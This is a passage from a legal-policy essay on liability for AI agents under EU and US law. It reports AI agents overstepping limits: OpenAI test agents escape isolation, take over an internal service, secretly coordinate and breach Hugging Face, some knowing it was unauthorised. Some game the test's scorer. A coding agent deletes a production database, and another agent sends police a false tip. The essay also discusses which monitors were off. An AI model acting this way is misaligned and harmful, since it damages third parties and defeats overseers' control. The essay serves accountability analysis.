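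The presumption from breach also applies only if the requirement breached meets three conditions. It must be mandatory, so breaking a voluntary standard or a supplier's own policy does not trigger the presumption. It must concern product safety. If a deployer fails to assign a competent overseer, as Article 26 of the AI Act requires, that failure concerns how the agent was used and hardly shows that the agent was defective. Finally, the requirement must aim to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A missing log meant to help investigators trace dangerous malfunctions may satisfy this condition, but an incomplete label about energy use will not support a claim for burns.

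Timing also limits the presumption, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems start to apply about a year after the directive at the earliest. Most household and office agents will never be classed as high-risk, so for them the presumption depends on other rules, such as the EU's general law on the safety of consumer products.

Even so, the arrangement resembles the one Arlen and Kraakman proposed, in which missing controls make a firm's position worse but good controls don't excuse the harm. It may fail if victims very rarely win in court against a compliant firm. The rich firm in the earlier example could buy visible controls for $50,000 and hidden care for $100,000 to reduce the chance of a $10 million error. Suppose the law now requires the visible controls, and victims win 90% of their claims if those controls are missing but only 60% if they are in place. The firm buys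 both because its expected costs are $360,000 with neither measure, $280,000 with hidden care only, $230,000 with visible controls only and $210,000 with both.

If victims win only 40% of their claims against a firm with the controls, the firm drops the hidden care, because visible controls alone cost it $170,000 and both measures cost $190,000. The tipping point is a win rate of one half, the same as for a discount on damages. A firm that pays in fewer than half of the cases in effect gets a discount of more than 50%, even though no statute grants one. If courts apply the presumption of "excessive difficulties" sparingly, as some businesses want, those businesses could therefore have less reason to take precautions that nobody can check. But if courts grant the presumption too easily, some firms will pay for harm that their agents did not cause.

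### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This makes sense for a kettle, because the maker has no influence over it once it is in someone's kitchen. The directive mostly removes this defence for software. A manufacturer cannot use the defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a substantial modification within its control, or from the lack of an update that was necessary for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. An agent that runs on its developer's servers may therefore never leave the developer's control. If the developer replaces the underlying model and the new one is dangerous, the developer is liable for it.

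The directive creates no duty to issue updates. A company that gives up the ability to update an old agent could regain the defence for later defects. That is a poor reason to end support, and EU cybersecurity law will require many manufacturers to support their software for years anyway. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification.

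A second important defence applies if the manufacturer proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, even if the manufacturer had not read the relevant research. The recitals apply this standard to the whole period in which the product was under the manufacturer's control. If researchers discover in an agent's third year that certain web pages can hijack it, the manufacturer cannot use the defence for an accident in the fourth.

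How well this defence works for AI agents will depend on how courts describe the defect. Suppose an agent wipes a disk because an unusual file name leads it to misread a request. A court could describe the defect as misreading that file name, which perhaps no test could reasonably have found, or as deleting files permanently without asking first, which any engineer could easily have found. The second description seems better, because the manufacturer could have prevented the loss without knowing about the file name. It also fits the recital on unexpected behaviour, which would have little effect if every surprising action counted as an undiscoverable defect.

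Countries may remove the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A victim could therefore win a case in Finland that she would lose in Germany.

### A burn, some photographs and a set of garden furniture

Suppose that in 2027 Judit, who lives in Budapest, subscribes to a household agent from a Danish company. It controls her hot water, does her shopping and tidies her files. That autumn the company sends out an update that makes the agent use more cheap night-time electricity, and it starts heating the water tank to 80 °C at three in the morning. Judit's brother is staying with her, and when he washes his hands at six the water burns them badly. In the same week the agent deletes eleven years of family photographs to free up storage and spends €2,300 on garden furniture that Judit never wanted.

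The brother has a good claim, although he never bought anything from the company. People are entitled to expect that an agent won't make an ordinary tap dangerous, and he can argue that this was an obvious malfunction. Burns are the typical result of overheated water, so once he establishes the defect, the court presumes the causal link. The company can't argue that the agent was safe on the day Judit subscribed, because its own update caused the problem. It would also struggle to show that the defect was undiscoverable, since measuring the water temperature for one night would have revealed it.

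The company could not reduce what it owes Judit's brother by pointing out that she had chosen the setting for maximum savings, because courts can reduce compensation only for the fault of the injured person or of someone that person is responsible for. If Judit had burned her own hands after carelessly refusing to install a correction, a court could reduce her compensation.

She can claim for the photographs if they were purely private. If the company can restore them, or she has copies on an old laptop, she has probably suffered no financial loss. If they are gone, she may be able to claim what she spends trying to get them back, but whether she can also be compensated for losing pictures of her children's first steps depends on Hungarian law. The furniture is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover, but EU consumer law will often let her return goods bought online within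 fourteen days.

Judit lives in Hungary, whose parliament was the first to adopt the new rules, in December 2025. Reed Smith found in a survey from late summer 2026 that Lithuania and Croatia had also finished adopting them, and that twelve countries had drafts, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. France, Austria, Ireland and four others had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

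Germany's parliament has since adopted its product liability reform. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* announced a vote for 8 October 2026, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed the adoption that week. In Austria, Januschewsky found on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

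The delay matters to victims because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If her country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. Where they can't, she may have to sue the state for failing to implement it. Someone injured by a new agent in Spain in January 2027 could therefore have a much harder case than Judit's brother.

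### PocketOS: nine seconds and no claim

Even if the directive had already been in force, no one could have used it to claim compensation for the best-known accident with a coding agent so far. The accident involved PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates it to 24 April 2026. *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*, from globalcommunityweekly, quotes the X post in which the company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened.

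Crane wrote that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had run into a problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command, for which Railway's system required no confirmation. It wiped the live database and the backups attached to the volume. The most recent backup that Crane could recover was three months old.

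PocketOS's backups may have been running perfectly, but they could not protect the company from the loss of the volume they belonged to. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks.

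Suppose the same thing happened to a company in Hungary in 2027. The company could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. A sole trader could not claim either, because she used the data for her work. The car rental firms could not claim for their lost bookings, which would be a business loss. A family that arrived at the counter, found no record of its booking and paid €400 more for another car would also get nothing, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

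If the same agent had deleted the only copy of a private person's family archive, that person could have sued Cursor's developer, and perhaps Anthropic if the model itself was defective.

Businesses can negotiate with suppliers, buy insurance and keep backups elsewhere, so the EU had a reason to leave them out of a directive for consumers. But a small company usually accepts a supplier's standard terms, which often limit liability to roughly what the customer has paid, and the directive forbids such limits only for the claims it covers. A developer that sells agents to businesses under a low limit pays only a small part of a large loss, and has little reason to spend more on preventing harm above the limit. It may still lose customers if the harm is widely publicized, as it was in Crane's post, which had 4.5 million views, but other victims may not attract as much attention.

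The Directive would not help the fish farm from the first example, because its loss is financial and the distributor that failed to pay it was only a deployer.

### The directive that would have reached deployers

The Commission had planned a second law for some of these cases, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022 on the same day as its draft of the Product Liability Directive. In July 2024 its officials adapted the text to the final AI Act (European Commission, *AI Liability Directive*, 2024). The proposal kept national negligence law, under which the victim must prove fault, damage and causation, but made two of the three easier to prove. It would have let companies as well as people claim for any kind of damage that national law already compensated.

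Under the 2022 proposal, a court could order the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care. The proposal also made it easier for claimants to prove causation. A claimant would first have to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the system's behaviour, unless the defendant disproved it.

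For a deployer of a high-risk system, the relevant breaches included failures to meet AI Act duties on instructions, monitoring, suspension and input data. A breach that leads only to a fine under the Act would have become the first step in a claim for damages.

Suppose the garden centre chain had ignored the provider's instructions and stopped the recruiter's daily checks to save money. An applicant whom the agent rejected because it misread his form could rely on that breach in a claim against the chain. If a daily check would probably have caught the misreading, the chain would have to prove that stopping the checks made no difference. The applicant would still need a national law that compensates people for a lost chance of a job. German negligence law, for example, generally does not cover purely financial losses.

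The proposal would not have helped him in the original version of the case, where the chain had followed every instruction. It tied compensation to the failure of a control, so the applicants could still have gone uncompensated if all of the deployer's controls were running. National courts might have demanded more care than the AI Act does, but the proposal would not have helped anyone prove that a deployer had failed to take it.

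PocketOS would also have gained little. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, and for other systems the presumption applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. Crane knew exactly which command had deleted his data. The hard part would have been showing that a supplier was at fault and that its contract let him recover the loss.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

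### The quarrel of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated AI policy, and the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about whether to bring such rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to present the directive again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Comparing AI to a phone charger, she said that if a charger exploded in someone's house, nobody would call it innovative and everyone would hold its manufacturer liable.

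Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who led the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, answered that the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet if they wanted more regulation. She believes the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not yet apply.

The Product Liability Directive already treats an agent that burns down a house much like a charger that does, so the charger is not a good example to use in arguing for a new law. The case for further rules rests on careless deployers and on losses the directive does not cover, such as PocketOS's database. Kokalari's answer, by contrast, relies too much on existing law. More time will bring the AI Act's duties into force, but those duties will not provide compensation for a rejected applicant or a company that has lost its data.

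Van Sparrentak's demand about testing addresses a gap in the directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an unreleased agent escapes from an internal test and damages someone else's property, the developer can argue that it did neither.

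## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and the US liability bills

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack computer systems when its agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, and for a week nobody there knew that they had. American senators, state attorneys general and lawyers have been arguing ever since about who should be held responsible for the break-in.

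### From the first warning to the last shutdown

OpenAI described several warnings in the technical report it published on 26 August. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, and that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to a hacking test called ExploitGym and to the agents' improvised message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service and knocked it offline, investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

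The agents got past their isolation again the next day by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to the company's own agents. On 20 July they linked the agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and began shutting down the tests. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. On 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

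OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it changed "could" to "should". The blog post concedes more, because a negligence claim depends on what a careful company should have done. But both statements include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", and a court would have to judge OpenAI by what its staff knew at the time.

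The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board existed, even though one team had seen it in May and the staff on call had seen it in June. As at Blue Bell and Boeing, the people who had the information lacked the power to act on it.

### Which safeguards were on

| Safeguard | During the tests | What OpenAI reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | On | The agents got past it |
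| Security monitoring of the research network | On | It produced alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Filters that block dangerous hacking tasks | Deliberately off | They would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe |
| The standard instructions and software around OpenAI's public models | Not used | With them, attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not used | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
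| Monitors that read the agents' written reasoning | Not running on these tests | The current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some of these. A filter that refuses hacking tasks would have hidden the abilities OpenAI wanted to measure. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards because the test was about hacking. However, this reason doesn't apply to the monitors. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a human does not make the agent worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have left it on without affecting the measurement. OpenAI explained that it had concentrated this monitoring on training runs and on the coding agents its staff use.

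The claim that monitors would have given more than a day's warning also needs some caution. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the version that passes the test may be better than the one it had in July. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the test continued after an alert on 27 June.

An inspector checking that day whether OpenAI's controls were in place and running would have approved of much of what they saw. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, the security tool had raised an alert, and trained staff had investigated it within the company's procedures. The weak point was the decision that followed the investigation. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it, which suggests that the earlier rules were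 unclear. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which is in effect a rebuttable presumption of danger.

### Who accepted responsibility

OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had caused the Hugging Face incident, and wrote in August that the incident "should never have occurred". The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own work, since the company paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

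OpenAI's obligations to Hugging Face are less clear. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and to publish the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a long account, helped with the investigation and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models. Delangue publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Two companies that expect to keep working together may prefer this to a lawsuit, but an arrangement based on goodwill does little for victims OpenAI has no incentive to help.

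The public account identifies OpenAI's decision-makers only by role, such as "on-call response staff". This has some merit, because if OpenAI had dismissed whoever answered the alert on 27 June, that person might have become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a company that had not settled who could stop a test. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether anyone senior has had to answer for resuming the tests on 7 July.

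The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI to learn whether managers reacted properly to the warnings, because independent reviewers did not cover this. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period begins on the day the tests resumed, after the May and June warnings. The reviewers also did not assess how effective the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had investigated. They did learn a great deal about why the agents attacked. For example, most had already found a way to produce the test's answers and attacked to trick its scoring system into accepting them.

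### Rogue agents or management decisions

Newspapers, politicians and AI companies have mostly described the agents as "rogue". In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object that this hides the decisions of the people in charge. OpenAI chose the agents' goals, loosened the rules for some tests, let a test continue after an alert and resumed testing after a serious compromise. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the term "AI model hazards", by which they mean ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held to account. They warn that an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved risks building the company's defence.

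The chronology weakens the case for a responsibility gap here. Matthias's argument for such a gap depends on nobody being able to predict what a learning machine will do. That might describe OpenAI's position in early May, but by 7 July its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, communicate in secret and take over an internal service. Asking why the staff continued after that does not require a special theory of machine agency.

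However, Nguyen and colleagues overstate parts of their case. They count 64 days from the first observation to the final shutdown, but OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests after 55 days. Their entry for 27 June mentions 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, but those figures come from the METR and Redwood review of the following month, and the staff on call in June had probably seen much less. Their claim that model outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans" also leaves out what was new about the incident, which was that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others saw the same message board and refused to take part. A company that fixed only its escalation rules would still have models inclined to cheat their way into other people's computers.

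Explanations of the model's behaviour can also trace it to management's decisions. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had given the agents tasks that might be impossible and an enormous budget for reasoning, and the agents kept trying riskier methods.

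### The inquiries and the lawsuit

By November 2026, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had opened inquiries into the incident. California has served a subpoena. On 28 September, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

The next day, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents, and is not asking for damages. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz (2026) that he hopes an order would push OpenAI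 and its competitors to change how they develop models (*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

California's Unfair Competition Law lets LASST challenge an unlawful business practice that caused it a loss, and LASST claims that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It argues that the practice was unlawful because the state's computer crime law prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to access it. It also argues that OpenAI can't blame its agents, because a California statute in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

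That statute removes an excuse, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The complaint alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI can reply that nobody there knew about the access to Hugging Face until 20 July. LASST can point to the earlier warnings, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's case as being that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. Although the suit is about the outcome, much depends on the controls, because wilful blindness would be very hard to prove if OpenAI could show that it had responded sensibly to each alert.

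OpenAI's spokesperson called the Hugging Face episode "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". In early October no judge had ruled on the case, which consisted only of the complaint and that reply. Much of LASST's evidence comes from what OpenAI chose to publish, so the suit could discourage candour in the same way as the suit over Boeing's compliance reports.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the White House

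Two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, admitted in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In early October Anthropic disclosed that an internal research agent had tried to fill in State Department visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*. The applications were incomplete, so nobody processed them, and the police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic told the authorities months after the incidents, apparently because it had only just found them in its logs.

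Liability for harm would have cost Anthropic almost nothing here, since hardly anyone suffered a loss. But a more convincing version of the same tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. Duties to have controls are useful here in a way that damages are not, because a company learns from a near miss like this only if it keeps logs and reads them, and the public learns of it only if the company has to report it.

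The White House responded on 9 October, when its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Kahn thought this was the closest the Trump administration had come to requiring anything of AI developers, although the statement specified no consequences for companies that disobeyed.

The administration mostly wants to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing law will be more effective than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should also step in if models get out of hand. The administration leaves controls to the companies. At a White House meeting on 29 September, AI executives signed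 a document recommending "layers of controls and audits", which Trump called "morally binding".

This position is defensible because courts have adapted negligence and product liability law to railways, cars and drugs without waiting for a statute on each. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that common law was flexible enough for new situations, and that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could both apply to AI companies. A rule Congress wrote in a hurry after one incident might also be a poor fit for the next.

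Bessent overstated the reach of existing law when he told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That is close to strict liability, and American law usually requires victims to prove more. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

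Weil's doubt is strongest when the developer was careful, because the administration's preferred law works best when the company has left a record of mistakes. After so many warnings, Hugging Face might well have a negligence claim against OpenAI, since negligence does not require intent. But if the agents had broken out of an isolated, expert-checked environment on the first day of testing and attacked Hugging Face within the hour, no human would have intended the attack or obviously been careless. Under a negligence rule, Hugging Face would then probably bear its own loss.

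### What the bills would ask about the controls

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change this. None would determine liability for the July 2026 incident, partly because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, but the incident shows how much the proposals differ.

| Proposal | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to show about the developer | Effect of proof that the controls were working |
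|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that its agent could hack | Would end the case if the safeguards were reasonable |
| AI LEAD Act, for careless design | It failed to take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm | Would end this claim if the care was reasonable |
| CLAIM Act draft | Its AI caused the harm | Would not matter |
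| SAFE AI Act draft | Its model harmed a third party through an unintended action | Would probably not matter |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the **AI Agent Accountability Act** at the end of September. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create criminal and civil liability. 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate rules for developers and operators. A developer would be liable if it failed to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage by hacking.

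OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing how well they could. The case would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would cite the isolation it had tested and the fact that nobody knew about the software flaws. A prosecutor would cite the monitors that were not running and the decision to resume on 7 July. OpenAI also operated the agents, but the rule for operators would be harder to apply because its staff did not know that an attack on another company was coming.

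The phrase "reasonable safeguards" allows a court to examine how good the safeguards were. It could find that isolation without monitoring is not reasonable for agents that have already broken out once. But judges and juries may find it easier to check whether a developer had each control on a list, especially when the accused could go to prison and gets the benefit of the doubt. If so, developers would have the incentive described earlier to buy whatever is on the list.

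**The AI LEAD Act.** Senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced this bill in September 2025, well before the incident. They were thinking mainly of chatbots and children. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, Durbin argues that letting victims sue will force companies to develop their products with safety in mind. The bill classifies AI systems as products. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a system's developer could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect present at deployment.

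Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* notes that a claimant bringing a design claim must prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. OpenAI has come close to supplying that proof by reporting how much better the agents behaved with its ordinary production safeguards. It could respond that those safeguards would have defeated the purpose of the test, which is true of the filters but not of the monitors.

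According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, so Hugging Face would not be excluded for being a company, as it would be under the EU's Product Liability Directive. But OpenAI could argue, as it could in Europe, that a research model it never released isn't a product and that nobody had deployed it. Laws that treat AI as a product are poorly suited to accidents in a company's own laboratory.

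The AI LEAD Act is more useful when the developer and the deployer are different companies. It extends liability to deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. A hospital that removed an agent's permission limits could be liable for what the agent did next. A deployer that used an unaltered agent as intended but without supervision might not be liable, unless a court counted the lack of supervision as misuse.

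Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. It would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would also make it easier for third parties to sue them. Hugging Face is a third party because it was not using the agents that attacked it. It would have to prove what its losses were and that OpenAI's agents caused them. The two companies' investigations have already established the cause in broad terms. OpenAI's isolation, alerts and monitors would not affect whether it had to pay.

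Of the three bills discussed so far, only this one would produce the same result for Hugging Face in Weil's worst case, where the agents escape on the first day despite every precaution. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to run its monitors on the tests in June, whether or not a court would later have noticed that the monitors were missing.

The SAFE AI Act discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why the test was still running, whereas courts award damages only after harm has occurred. The draft combines regulation with liability, a combination that is usually best in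 Shavell's model.

### Objections to strict liability

Ohm, who defended the flexibility of existing law, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Kahn compares this rule to the one for tiger owners, who in many places have to pay when the animal hurts someone. The comparison fits OpenAI's hacking test better than it fits most uses of AI, because OpenAI had removed some restraints from its agents to see how dangerous the agents were.

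Critics think such rules would hold back American AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) made that complaint about the AI LEAD Act. The complaint applies more strongly to strict liability, because the Act mostly requires proof of carelessness. At the Senate hearing, the Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worried about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). One reply is that accidents also cause delay and expense. OpenAI lost weeks of training to the break-in and had to delay its next model, Astra. But this happened without any new statute, which gives some support to people who think embarrassment and lost time are incentive enough, although those incentives did not prevent the break-in in July.

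Kahn adds that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Liability might not work if the company can't pay or the victim never finds out who attacked it. Neither was a problem in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI is rich and Hugging Face had a security team that detected the intrusion and found traces pointing to OpenAI's systems. A dentist whose patient records disappeared would be less likely to find out who was responsible. A duty to report incidents may help her more than a generous rule on damages, because she can't sue until somebody tells her whom to sue.

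The objection about open models is harder to answer. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot monitor it or take it back. Under strict liability, the developer might have to pay for attacks by strangers who removed the safeguards. Small developers might stop publishing, which would hurt defenders. Hugging Face itself used open-source models to investigate the break-in. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban such models, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that the models help defenders on balance.

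Congress could shift liability to whoever removes a model's safeguards, much as the AI LEAD Act does with deployers who alter a system. This would be fair to the developer, but it may leave the victim with only a claim against an anonymous hacker. Someone has to bear that loss, and a developer that releases a model knowing it can't recall it has at least chosen to take the risk.

A developer that has to pay for any harm an airline's booking agent causes might prefer to run the booking service itself, where it can control the agent. It could also charge the airline more or write permission limits into the contract, and a rule that made the airline share the liability would reduce the developer's incentive to take over the service. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm,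 or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. The Hugging Face incident is of little help in deciding how to divide liability between developers and deployers, since OpenAI was both.

Strict liability might also discourage testing. A company that has to pay for every escape could decide to run fewer experiments like ExploitGym, which help it decide which safeguards its public models need. But a company that skipped these experiments would release models it understood less well and would pay for the harm they did. If the law is equally strict about released models and models under test, running the experiments with better containment is usually cheaper than skipping them. The law could be stricter about tests if developers of released products had a defence for taking reasonable precautions. Companies would then have a reason to test less and leave customers to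 discover what a model can do.

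## Legal defences for companies that had reasonable procedures

British criminal law already has a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions. Since September 2025, a large organisation commits a crime in the UK if someone who works for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The UK has similar offences for failing to prevent bribery and failing to prevent others from helping with tax evasion. American federal courts can reduce a convicted company's fine if it had a good compliance programme. Several US states have passed or considered AI rules that reward companies for their controls.

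These rewards differ in strength. A complete defence ends the case against the company. Partial credit reduces what the company pays but leaves it guilty or liable. A presumption of reasonable care only settles which side has to bring evidence.

| Rule | Type | What the company has to show | What the rule affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence of failure to prevent fraud | Complete defence | Reasonable procedures at the time of the fraud | Prosecution for this offence |
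| US federal sentencing guidelines | Partial credit | An effective compliance programme | The fine after a conviction |
| Texas AI law | Presumption | Nothing | Penalties the attorney general seeks |
| Texas AI law | Complete defence | It discovered the violation in one of the ways the law lists | Penalties the attorney general seeks |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law (repealed) | Presumption | It performed the duties in the law | The attorney general's lawsuits |
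| Colorado's 2024 AI law (repealed) | Complete defence | It found and corrected the violation and followed a recognised framework | The attorney general's lawsuits |
| Colorado's 2026 AI law | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Illinois bill SB 3444 (not passed) | Complete defence | It published a safety protocol and a report, and was not reckless | All liability for the largest harms |

### What a British company has to prove

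The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* covers organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. A prosecutor has to prove that an "associated person" committed fraud and intended the organisation or its clients to benefit, but not that any senior manager knew. Associated persons are employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services on the organisation's behalf. The organisation can avoid conviction by proving that it had reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none. Slaughter and May's *Countdown to Compliance* calls this a complete defence.

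The two sides face different standards of proof. The prosecutor has to prove the fraud to the criminal standard, even if nobody has charged the person who committed it. The organisation only has to show that its procedures were more likely than not reasonable, but if it has no evidence, its defence fails. In the fish farm's negligence claim, missing evidence would hurt the farm instead.

The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), sets out six principles: commitment from top management, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. A company can follow the guidance strictly and still have no defence if it never addressed an unusual risk in its business. Departing from the guidance does not rule out the defence. However, having no risk assessment will rarely be reasonable,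 and an outdated one may cause the defence to fail.

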